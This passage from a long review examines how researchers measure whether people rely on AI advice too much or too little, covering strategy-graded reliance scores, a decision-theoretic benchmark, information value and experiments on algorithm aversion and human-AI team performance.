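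She can raise either score by making worse decisions. If she always follows the program, her RAIR is 100% and her RSR is 0%. If she never follows it, the scores swap. The average of the two is 50% for both habits, although always following gets 85 welds right and never following gets 75. The average gives equal weight to the disagreements where the program is right and those where she is right, even though the first kind is twice as common. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports accuracy on the disputed cases, which gives each case equal weight. It is 67% for always following and 33% for never following.

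She does no better on the other measures. Under the traditional view, she over-relied on 7 of the program's 15 wrong answers, or 47%, because the five welds that she and the program both got wrong now count against her. Under the appropriateness view, the figure is 2 out of 10. Her final answer matches the program's on 88 welds, but the program is right on only 85, so her reliance is excessive by the acceptance-rate test.

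Schemmer and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to spot, from random ones, which nobody can, and they accept that random errors make scores of 100% unattainable in practice. They therefore call reliance appropriate when operator and machine together do better than either alone, which is known as complementary performance. That standard can also be impossible to meet. If the inspector could learn nothing from the type of seam, she could do no better than follow the program every time. She would then get the same 85 answers right as the program, so her reliance would not count as appropriate.

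### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld distinguish two standards of "appropriate reliance" that are often conflated. Reliance is appropriate by the *outcome-graded* standard if the operator accepts the machine's answer when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. It is appropriate by the *strategy-graded* standard if she accepts the answer when the machine can be expected to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. The traditional and appropriateness views both use the outcome-graded standard.

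They object to outcome grades for two reasons. First, nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the result is in. Under outcome grades, a patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky outcome chose inappropriately. Second, identical choices can get opposite grades. Suppose two loan applications contain exactly the same information, and a lender follows an AI's recommendation to approve both. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the lender is graded right to rely on the AI for the first loan and wrong to rely on it for the second.

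The straight seams are another example. The inspector can't tell the two disputed welds that the program gets wrong from the 16 it gets right, so following it on all 18 is a good strategy, even though it gives two wrong answers. If she had stubbornly kept her own answer on one of those two, her RSR would have gone up, but she would have been marked down if graded on strategy.

To apply a strategy grade, though, one has to decide what information to base the expectation on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including the machine's past performance, the features of the case, and the particular answer it gives. If the inspector considers only past performance, she should follow the program even on elbows, because it is right more often than she is overall. If she also considers the type of seam, following it on elbows is a mistake. Under the earlier test for judging reliability, she should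 use whatever she could have learned with almost no effort, which here includes the shape of the pipe.

Fok and Weld's rule is to rely on whoever is more likely to be correct, which works only when all errors are equally harmful. When some errors are worse than others, a strategy grade should be based on the expected harm of each choice instead.

Some published findings of bias look doubtful when checked this way. Campagner and colleagues measure *self-anchoring bias* with an odds ratio that compares how often people reject right advice with how often they accept it. A value of 1 means the two are equally common, and the radiologists scored 6.94. But the AI in that study was right 80% of the time, and the radiologists 79% before seeing its advice. With only two possible answers, each side must have been right in about half of their disagreements. Unless something in the scans showed when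 the AI was right, the radiologists lost almost no accuracy by keeping their own answers.

Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review study is open to a similar doubt. They describe its RAIR of 30% as showing severe under-reliance. Their AI was 86% accurate in general, but they chose the reviews so that it was right on only half, and they didn't tell participants how well it performed. Participants working alone were right on about 55% of the reviews, so when they disagreed with the AI, they were slightly more likely to be right. A participant who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore all of it. If she had known the AI was 86% accurate in general, she would have had good reason to follow it every time, and she would have got half the reviews wrong because of how they were chosen.

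Outcome grades are still useful for comparing designs. If a researcher randomly assigns people to two versions of a display and gives both groups the same cases, luck largely averages out, and the unavoidable misses are the same for both. RAIR and RSR then show whether a design helps people take good advice, resist bad advice, or both, without the researcher needing to know what anyone was thinking. High scores can also reveal information that nobody had considered. If experienced inspectors reached 95% on both scores with the same 100 welds, they would have to be seeing something besides the type of seam.

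These scores are much less suitable for judging one person. Each participant in the hotel-review experiment saw only about four cases of each kind of disagreement. Someone whose choices were as good as the weld inspector's, with an 80% chance of the right outcome in each case, would score 50% or less on four cases about 18% of the time.

Good reliance scores don't guarantee good answers either. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations are so clear that both can always tell when it is right, so they accept its answer then and otherwise rely on themselves. By the outcome standard, both rely on the AI almost perfectly. But Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. An employer choosing between them should look at their final accuracy.

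Fok and Weld prefer strategy grades, and they are right when the question is whether a person relied too much or too little. Strategy grades take more work, because the researcher has to establish what information the operator could see and how useful it was. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) does this by calculating what a rational decision-maker would achieve in the same task.

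## How is reliance scored against what a rational operator would do?

People who work with a machine's advice often do better than people alone but worse than the machine alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But when researchers grade each choice by its outcome, several attribute most of the lost performance to people accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman resolve this contradiction by scoring how often an operator follows the machine separately from how well she chooses when to follow it.

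The method treats the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the operator's own answer and the machine's. A decision-maker, usually the operator, picks one. The *reliance level* $\gamma$ is the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker picks the machine's answer.

The method then needs two reference scores. The *rational baseline* is the expected score of someone who knows how good each party is overall but must follow the same one every time, so it equals the higher of the operator's and the machine's expected scores when each works alone. The *rational benchmark*, $R$, is the expected score of an ideal reasoner who sees the case and both answers, updates by Bayes' rule, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The benchmark minus the baseline, $\Delta$, is the *value of rational complementation*, which measures the potential gain from choosing case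 by case.

For the 100 welds in the previous section, the baseline is the program's 85 correct verdicts. The ideal reasoner follows the program on straight seams and the inspector on elbows, which gives 65 + 16 + 8 = 89 correct verdicts, so the value of combining them is four welds. The ideal reasoner accepts the program's answer in 18 of 30 disputes, so the *appropriate reliance level* is 60%. An operator who accepts the program's answer in more than 60% of disputes over-relies on it, and one who accepts it in fewer under-relies.

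An explanation of the program's verdict can help real people get closer to the benchmark, but it can't raise the benchmark itself. The explanation is derived from the case and the verdict, and the ideal reasoner already has both.

### Splitting the lost score

Suppose an operator with reliance level $\gamma$ scores $B$ on average. To find out why she falls short of $R$, the method adds a further reference score, $R_m(\gamma)$, the best anyone could do while following the machine in exactly that share of disagreements. To compute it, one ranks the disagreements by the machine's expected advantage over the operator and accepts the machine's answer from the top of the list down until the share reaches $\gamma$. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

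$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m(\gamma)}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m(\gamma) - B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the machine too much or too little overall, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. The operator and the machine together beat the better of the two alone only if the losses add up to less than 1. Here are five operators, with average scores for those who choose at random:

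| Policy in disputes | Reliance level | Score | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow on straight seams only | 60% | 89 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow | 100% | 85 | 85 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follow in 60%, at random | 60% | 81 | 89 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Follow in 80%, at random | 80% | 83 | 87 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Never follow | 0% | 75 | 75 | 3.5 | 0 |

The operator who follows the program at random in 60% of disputes has exactly the appropriate reliance level, yet she gets fewer welds right than the program alone, so it seems wrong to call her reliance appropriate. The term is defensible as long as researchers report both numbers, because the 60% describes only how often she follows the program, and the discrimination loss of 2.0 measures how badly she chooses when to follow it.

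However, the appropriate level of 60% is a good target only for an operator who would follow the program in the right cases. An operator who can't tell good advice from bad does better the more often she follows the program, all the way up to 100%. Moving from 60% to 80% takes her further from the appropriate level, but she gets two more welds right. The four researchers acknowledge that a measure aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other as well.

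An intervention can also change how much people rely on a machine without improving their choices. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three interventions for users of language models. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after poor decisions about when to rely on the model.

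The method measures losses in score, so it penalizes some departures from the appropriate level more than others. An operator who follows the program in 80% of disputes, and chooses those disputes as well as possible, has a reliance loss of 0.5. At 40%, her loss would be about 1.2, because she would be rejecting advice on straight seams, where the program is nearly always right.

Dividing by $\Delta$ makes the losses unstable when combining the two parties' judgments adds little to the score. If the program and the inspector had each been right in six of the 12 disputes on elbows, always following the program would have been as good as any other policy. Every reliance level from 60% to 100% could have reached the top score, and $\Delta$ would have been zero, leaving both losses undefined.

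### Estimating the benchmark

Researchers have to estimate from their own data how often each party is right in each kind of case, and the benchmark depends on how finely they divide the cases. For the disputed welds, the possibilities range widely:

| Groups of disputed welds | Benchmark | Appropriate level |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85 | 100% |
| Two, by type of seam | 89 | 60% |
| Thirty, one for each weld | 95 | 67% |

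In the last row, the "ideal reasoner" knows who turned out to be right about each weld. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, which means that the rule fits chance features of one set of data and would do worse on new cases. It turns the strategy grade back into an outcome grade. Against a benchmark of 95, an inspector who follows the best policy available to her would have a reliance loss of 0.2 and a discrimination loss of 0.4, even though she made no mistake.

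This is a common problem, because most experiments use texts or images and nearly every one is unique. The researchers therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat the sample as if it were the whole population, as in the last row. For the lower bound, they use a clustering algorithm to group similar cases and let the ideal reasoner see only which group a case belongs to. Discarding information can only lower the benchmark. To decide how many groups to use, they learn the best choice for each group from one part of the data and test it on the rest. More groups bring the estimate closer to the true benchmark but widen the gap between the results on the two parts, so they choose a number that balances these effects. They also repeat the calculations on many random resamples to see how much the results vary.

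Even two groups can be too many when there are few cases. If the program and the inspector were equally good on elbows, one or the other would be right in at least 8 of 12 disputes 39% of the time. A careful manager would check the pattern on another batch of welds before trusting the 89.

### Three experiments rescored

The researchers applied the method to three published experiments, using the upper bound for the main analysis and the lower bound as a check.

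Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid workers. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. A program that did the same task was right 87% of the time. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who saw the program's verdicts were right 61.9% of the time, and those who also saw a statement of its accuracy were right 74.6% of the time.

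In the reanalysis, the program alone did better than people in every condition, and the benchmark was only slightly above the program. A judgement barely better than a coin toss adds almost nothing to a verdict that is right 87% of the time, so the experiment left little room for complementary performance, and the reanalysis rightly calls it poorly suited to studying that question. The units also become awkward here. If the benchmark were 88%, people scoring 74.6% would have a total loss of more than 13.

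From the same data, the researchers also suggest, less convincingly, that the accuracy statement helped people see which verdicts to follow. People who saw the verdict with the influential words highlighted scored 72.5%. Their reliance loss was similar to that of people who saw the statement, but their discrimination loss was larger. However, the statement was the same for every review, so it couldn't single out any particular one, and a gap of two points could be due to chance with 1,600 judgements in each condition.

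Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied people and a program whose accuracy was more closely matched. They used 20 four-choice logic questions from preparation material for the US law school admission test. The program got 65% right, and people in a pilot got 67%. Each condition had about 100 participants. Those who saw the program's answer and its confidence did about 20% better than people alone, and they also beat the program. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. The explanations tended to raise accuracy when the program was right and lower it when the program was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues took as a sign of over-reliance.

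The reanalysis confirms that people followed the program more often than the ideal reasoner would. But their reliance loss was minor, and most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. This suggests that reminding people that the program fails on a third of the questions would do little good, because they need help recognizing which questions it gets wrong.

The size of that discrimination loss depends heavily on the benchmark. The program always gives the same answer to a given question, so a reasoner who has the data knows which 13 of the 20 it gets right. She can follow it on those and take the human answer on the other seven. If people do as well on those seven as on the rest, she will score about 88%. A participant reading a question for the first time couldn't have known whether the program gets it right. The researchers report the same pattern with the lower bound, which helps, but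 a random split of the answers leaves the same 20 questions in both parts, so the test can't show how the rule would do on new questions.

In both experiments, each participant saw a case only once, either with the program's answer or without it. The reanalysis therefore has to model the participant's unaided answer as a draw from the answers people give to that case. A "disagreement" is then between the program and a typical person, so the participant may have agreed with the program from the start.

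Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, had 531 people predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years. Participants gave a probability and a yes-or-no answer for each offender. In the main part of the experiment, they also saw the estimate of a risk-assessment program that was right about 66% of the time. About half saw the estimate immediately, and the others answered first and could then revise. The two groups' final yes-or-no answers were almost equally accurate, at 57.4% and 57.6%.

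The reanalysis's conclusion that people are better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no answers rests on a misleading comparison, because it scores both as one minus the squared error. Someone who always says "50%" then scores 0.75, while someone whose yes-or-no answers are right 57.6% of the time scores 0.576. Comparing aided with unaided answers of the same kind is more informative. People's aided probabilities were better than their unaided ones, but their yes-or-no answers were about as good either way. This fits Fogliato and colleagues' finding that participants who answered first moved their probabilities an average of 37% of the way towards the program's, but changed only 10% of their yes-or-no answers. People also didn't convert one kind of answer into the other consistently. In about a quarter of the cases where they put the chance of re-arrest below 50%, they still predicted re-arrest.

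Answering first made no difference to accuracy. In the main reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. In the appendix, which uses the lower bound, their reliance loss was higher, so it remains unclear whether answering first helps.

### Counting the operator's effort

The reanalyses score only the answers, not the operator's effort. The inspector has to read all 100 images to get 89 verdicts right instead of 85. Those four extra correct verdicts justify the effort only if avoiding one wrong verdict is worth more than 25 readings. If it is worth less, she should leave every weld to the program, and a reliance loss of 1.0 would result from a sensible choice.

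Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *When Thinking Pays Off*, using a version of the delegation threshold. A rational person may accept answers from a machine less accurate than she is to save effort, even with perfect information about both. The paper calls this over-reliance and attributes it to the way people are paid.

One study tested different ways of paying 180 people to identify objects in distorted images. Of the 30 images, ten favoured the AI, ten favoured people and ten favoured neither. Some participants earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Others earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had solved the image themselves. For the rest, the bonus was 6 pence but applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence. This selective bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results, while the bonus on every image encouraged people to pursue it even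 when this made them less accurate.

Whether the participants without a bonus were making a mistake depends on whose payoffs count. Accepting a slightly worse answer to save effort can be right for an employee who does the work but bears only a small part of the harm from errors. Her employer may reasonably want her to try harder. But if the employer also pays for her time, some apparent over-reliance may suit them both, and a bonus that removed it would waste money.

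The scoring method can account for effort in principle, because researchers can choose any payoffs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), for example, has a formula that includes the effort of doing the task, checking the machine's work, and redoing it when the check finds an error. With the 2024 method, researchers would have to change the payoffs and also let the ideal reasoner accept the machine's answer without looking at the case, because the method assumes that the operator has already worked out her own answer.

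### Facts the operator never had

The ideal reasoner knows how often the inspector and the program are each right on each type of seam. An inspector who knows only the two overall records should follow the program every time, but the method still gives her a reliance loss of 1.0.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), two of whom helped develop the method, argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can blame a poor score on bias only if participants received the information a rational agent would need to find the best decision. This information includes how the researchers will score the answers. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

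In Lai and Tan's experiment, the display stated the program's accuracy in only one of the five conditions that showed its verdicts. Participants in the other four had no way of knowing that they should follow the program nearly every time, so their reliance loss is weak evidence of poor judgement.

Hullman and colleagues describe a way to make the standard fairer. Before the test, researchers can show participants a set of past cases with the machine's predictions and the true outcomes, then calculate the benchmark for a reasoner who has learned only from those cases. If the inspector had seen ten disputed welds before starting, the right comparison would be with someone who drew the best conclusions from those ten.

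The developers also reply that the benchmark doesn't assume people are rational. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a theoretical basis for comparison with what people do. This is a good defence if the aim is to find out how much better the decisions could be. A large loss then means that better information, a better display or better training could improve them. To show that the operator chose badly, one would still need to know what she could have learned.

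### Answers that neither party gave

An inspector who disagrees with the program about the depth of a crack may reasonably choose a figure between the two estimates. The 2024 method doesn't allow this, because its decision-maker must pick one of the two answers. Its developers acknowledge this limit for numerical estimates, but it also affects multiple-choice questions. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out, a person and an AI may together reach an option that neither had proposed. The benchmark is therefore the best result possible from choosing between the two answers, and a good team could exceed it.

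Guo and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025 by measuring the value of information directly. Their ideal reasoner may take any available decision after seeing some set of signals $V$, such as the features of a case, a person's judgement or a machine's prediction. Let $R(V)$ be her expected payoff and $R(\varnothing)$ her payoff if she sees nothing. The *information value* of $V$ is $R(V) - R(\varnothing)$. The *complementary information value* of $V$, given decisions $D$ that somebody has already made, is

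$$R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

This is how much an ideal reasoner who knew those decisions would gain by also learning $V$. The parts factory shows how it works. With independent errors, and a miss as costly as five false alarms, the figures per 1,000 parts are:

| What the ideal reasoner sees | Cost of errors | Information value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 0 |
| The machine's verdicts | 230 | 270 |
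| The inspector's verdicts | 190 | 310 |
| Both | 158 | 342 |

The machine's verdicts are worth 270 by themselves but add only 32 to the inspector's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies this distinction to AI models. A higher score on a standard test is evidence that a model's answers are worth more on their own, but someone choosing an assistant needs to know how much those answers add to the information its user already has.

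Information value measures how much an ideal reader could gain from a set of decisions, which may be more than the decisions themselves achieve. An inspector who got every verdict backwards would have perfect information value, because the reader could reverse them all.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to data on 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or faked, with help available from a program that was about 65% accurate. The program's predictions contained about 65% of the value in all the available signals, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. The judgements people made after seeing the predictions contained only about 30%, so people left much of the information in the predictions unused.

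The measure can also identify information that people overlook. In the same data, information about whether a face flickered added more to people's judgements than to the program's predictions, which suggests that people underused it. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposed designing explanations to draw attention to such signals, though its method covers only signals that researchers have recorded. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea to written material by training language models to find and explain useful signals that the decision-maker hasn't used.

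In an experiment with 421 people, Guo and colleagues tested whether complementary information helps in practice. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised the estimates after seeing predictions from one of two AIs, which had typical errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One AI used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, and its predictions had nearly twice as much complementary value as the other AI's. Some participants also saw how much each feature had affected the prediction, and some of those saw highlights on the features that added most to what people already knew.

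The AI with more to add reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points on average, and the AI with less to add reduced them by 6.0. With the highlights, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. These figures imply that the ranking reversed without the highlights. If the groups were about equal in size, the AI with less to add reduced errors by about 6.3 points in the remaining conditions, and the other by about 5.9. People seem to have benefited from the extra information only when the display showed them where it was.

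## How far do people depart from the standard?

Experiments have found people relying on machines too much and too little, sometimes in the same task. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe one such task in *A Framework of Automation Use*. Students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. Each photograph appeared for about three quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. The students also got verdicts from a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a program that scanned each photograph for signs of a human being.

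### Looking for soldiers

In the experiment that found over-reliance, the students saw the detector's verdict before giving their own. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports that 91 students judged 226 slides, either alone or with a detector that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Those with a detector knew how reliable it was. Their error rate was 0.27 on slides the detector got wrong and 0.13 on slides it got right. The researchers counted errors on the slides it got wrong as misuse and errors on the slides it got right as disuse, and concluded that misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

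Those are outcome grades, and a strategy grade gives a different result. A student who always followed the detector would be wrong on every slide it got wrong, which looks like extreme misuse, but with the best detector she would be wrong on only 10% of all slides. The two error rates are averages over the three groups, so applying them to each group gives only a rough comparison:

| Detector's reliability | Errors if always followed | Students' errors |
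|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 14% |
| 75% | 25% | 17% |
| 60% | 40% | 19% |

The students did better than the machine alone when they worked with the weaker detectors. With the best detector, they would have done better to follow it every time, so their main failing was under-reliance. Their true shortfall was probably larger, because the researchers calculated the error rates partly from confidence ratings, a method that tends to give a lower figure than the share of wrong answers.

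In related experiments from 1999, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence before seeing the detector's answer. After 200 slides, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether her own answers or the detector's would earn her 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Among students who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a study by Moes and others in which 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

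The coupon choice is better evidence of under-reliance than the error rates are of over-reliance. The student knew both records, both kinds of error cost her the same, and she had already done the work. But she had little to lose. If she was wrong on 20% of slides and the detector on 10%, choosing her own answers reduced her expected earnings from $4.50 to $4.00. If she was willing to give up 50 cents in coupons to have her own work count, her choice was not a mistake.

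Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast between the experiments to the order of events. People who see a machine's answer first may show *automation bias*, a term Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced for using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Professionals may do this too. In a 1994 study, many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. Order may not fully explain the soldier experiments, though, because one measured errors on each slide and the other measured a single choice about the whole record.

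The students who refused the detector may not have started out with a low opinion of machines. In a 2002 study by the same group, students who had not yet seen an aid's answers predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors in 200 slides and a human aid about 46. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they especially notice its errors. A detector that makes 20 errors may therefore disappoint even a student who makes 40.

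### Misjudging the machine, or choosing against it

In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) described three reasons an operator may fail to use a better machine. She may not notice that she has a choice, she may not realise that the machine is better, or she may realise it and turn the machine down anyway. In a 2007 paper they concentrated on two kinds of failure. An *appraisal error* is misjudging whether the operator or the machine will do better, and an *intent error* is choosing the worse option despite knowing which is better.

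Showing an operator the machine's record can correct an appraisal error, but not an intent error. Most of the students who chose their own answers after seeing the totals seem to have made intent errors, unless they doubted the figures. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, proposed that operators make more of these errors the more personally invested they are in working unaided. They called this the John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill.

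Appraisal errors can greatly reduce performance even when people are willing to delegate. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, had people classify images, alone or with an AI that was more accurate on average. In one arrangement, people decided which images to hand to the AI. In another, the AI passed images to people when its confidence was low. Only the second arrangement did better than the AI alone.

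People delegated poorly because they misjudged their own ability. According to *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a talk on the same research, they often misjudged how difficult the hard images were, so they handed over the wrong ones. The 2024 scoring method would classify this as discrimination loss. If they had delegated well, they could in theory have outperformed every other arrangement. Participants who received a delegation strategy tried to follow it diligently, so aversion to the AI does not explain the result.

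### Trust against self-confidence

Operators' choices roughly follow their opinions of the machine and themselves. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. In one version of the experiment, participants worked two hours a day for three days while one subsystem failed from time to time. They rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

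*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant. Trust fell after a fault, and the effect was spread over several trials. Trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias towards one mode of control together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the automatic controllers. Operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it, as they should.

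The delegation threshold requires roughly this weighing of trust against self-confidence. The standing biases are harder to justify, because they corresponded to general attitudes towards automation rather than to anything about this plant. Participants also rarely changed how they controlled a subsystem during a session, even after it failed. This may not have been stubbornness. Faults occurred under both manual and automatic control, so a fault was weak evidence that switching would help.

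Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found the same relationship in newer simulations. The more people's trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used it. Making a warehouse task harder changed neither their self-confidence nor their use of the automation. In a task of detecting hostile ships, use differed only between the easiest and hardest of four levels of difficulty. In Patton's last experiment, however, perceived workload did affect people's choices. An operator who doesn't notice that a task has become harder will therefore keep doing work she should now hand over to the automation.

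In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues described earlier, people's beliefs about the AI influenced delegation most for grammar questions, where the AI was usually wrong, and least for questions about pictures, where people already delegated often. People who generally trusted automation more also delegated more, but knowledge of AI had no reliable effect.

### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants often preferred a human forecaster, sometimes themselves, even after seeing the algorithm do better. They also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants gave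 advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

These results conflict less than their names suggest, because participants faced different choices. Logg and colleagues tested whether people preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's, mostly without first showing them the algorithm fail. The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise. The soldier experiments fit this pattern, since students expected fewer errors from a machine than from another person, but most chose their own judgment over the machine's.

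Some apparent aversion to machines is a preference for one's own judgement over anyone else's. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what participants believed was another person. Participants made too little use of both.

Reliance also depends on the task and on how much control people keep. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for tasks that seemed objective. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. None of these experiments alone shows that people are generally averse to machines or generally fond of them.

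### When one error is enough

It can be rational to stop using a machine after seeing it fail, depending on the kind of failure. Suppose a student gets 75% of the slides right by herself. She believes that a working detector gets 90% right, but that there is a 5% chance that hers is broken and gets only half right. Overall, she expects it to get 88% right, so she should follow it if she must rely on either the detector or her own judgment for every slide.

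Suppose the detector then misses a soldier standing in plain view, a mistake that a working detector would make on only one such slide in a hundred. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is broken rises from 5% to 72%. Her estimate of its reliability falls to 61%, so she should stop using it. If it instead misses a well-hidden soldier, which a working detector would do on three such slides in ten, the chance that it is broken rises only to 8%. Her estimate falls to 87%, so she should keep using it.

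A machine's mistakes may deserve more weight than an equal number of human mistakes if they suggest a malfunction. This reason is weaker when the operator has a long record to go on. If she knows that the detector made 20 errors in 200 slides and she made 40, any absurd mistake she remembers is already among the 20. She should not count it again unless it suggests that the detector has recently broken or will fail more often on future slides.

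Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study changed their beliefs too little after each result, so people who drop a machine too quickly are also not simply overreacting to evidence in general. Someone who starts with a high opinion of her own ability can underreact to a machine's record and still refuse to use the machine.

### The average across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) estimates how well people and AI systems do together on average, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper expresses each difference as *Hedges' g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

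People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The second comparison uses something close to the rational baseline, so in the average experiment it would have been better to pick the stronger party and let it decide everything. The average conceals large differences:

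| Results included | Together, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |

The last figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creating and choosing was statistically significant.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. The researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

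Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible reason is that people start from their own answer and change it only when the AI's seems clearly better. That habit works well for someone who is usually right, but with hotel reviews it means rejecting a lot of good advice. Both explanations could be true, and the meta-analysis does not separate them.

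The figure of −0.23 does not measure irrationality, because many participants did not know which party was better, and it does not account for the effort that advice may have saved them. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because it compares them with whichever party scored higher in each experiment, and that party may have done so partly by luck. The participants included doctors, but also students and crowd workers, and they did tasks that researchers had chosen to study.

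In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the result is mainly about advice. Only three experiments divided the subtasks between people and AI in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, so we can't conclude much from them. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

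### What has changed with generative AI

The same team has since built a self-updating version of the analysis that covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report results up to 26 October 2026 from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

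The evidence that the shortfall has grown since 2024 is weak. The confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the earlier figure, and removing unusual experiments reduces the estimate to 0.20. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, so the comparison rests on far less evidence than 420 papers would provide. Other AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they treat as a sanity check. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments must have used models older than those available in late 2026.

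People and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments that included explanations, unlike in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these patterns are exploratory, because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others.

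Newer experiments also let people choose how much to hand over. According to *Delegating or Doing* (2026), earlier work found that people strongly prefer to keep control and have the machine help. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much people lose by acting on this preference. They had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game an AI adviser proposed offers, in another a coach commented on the player's own offers, and in a third a delegate could trade for the player. Players could also act alone on any turn. All three forms of help used the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that bargained better than people.

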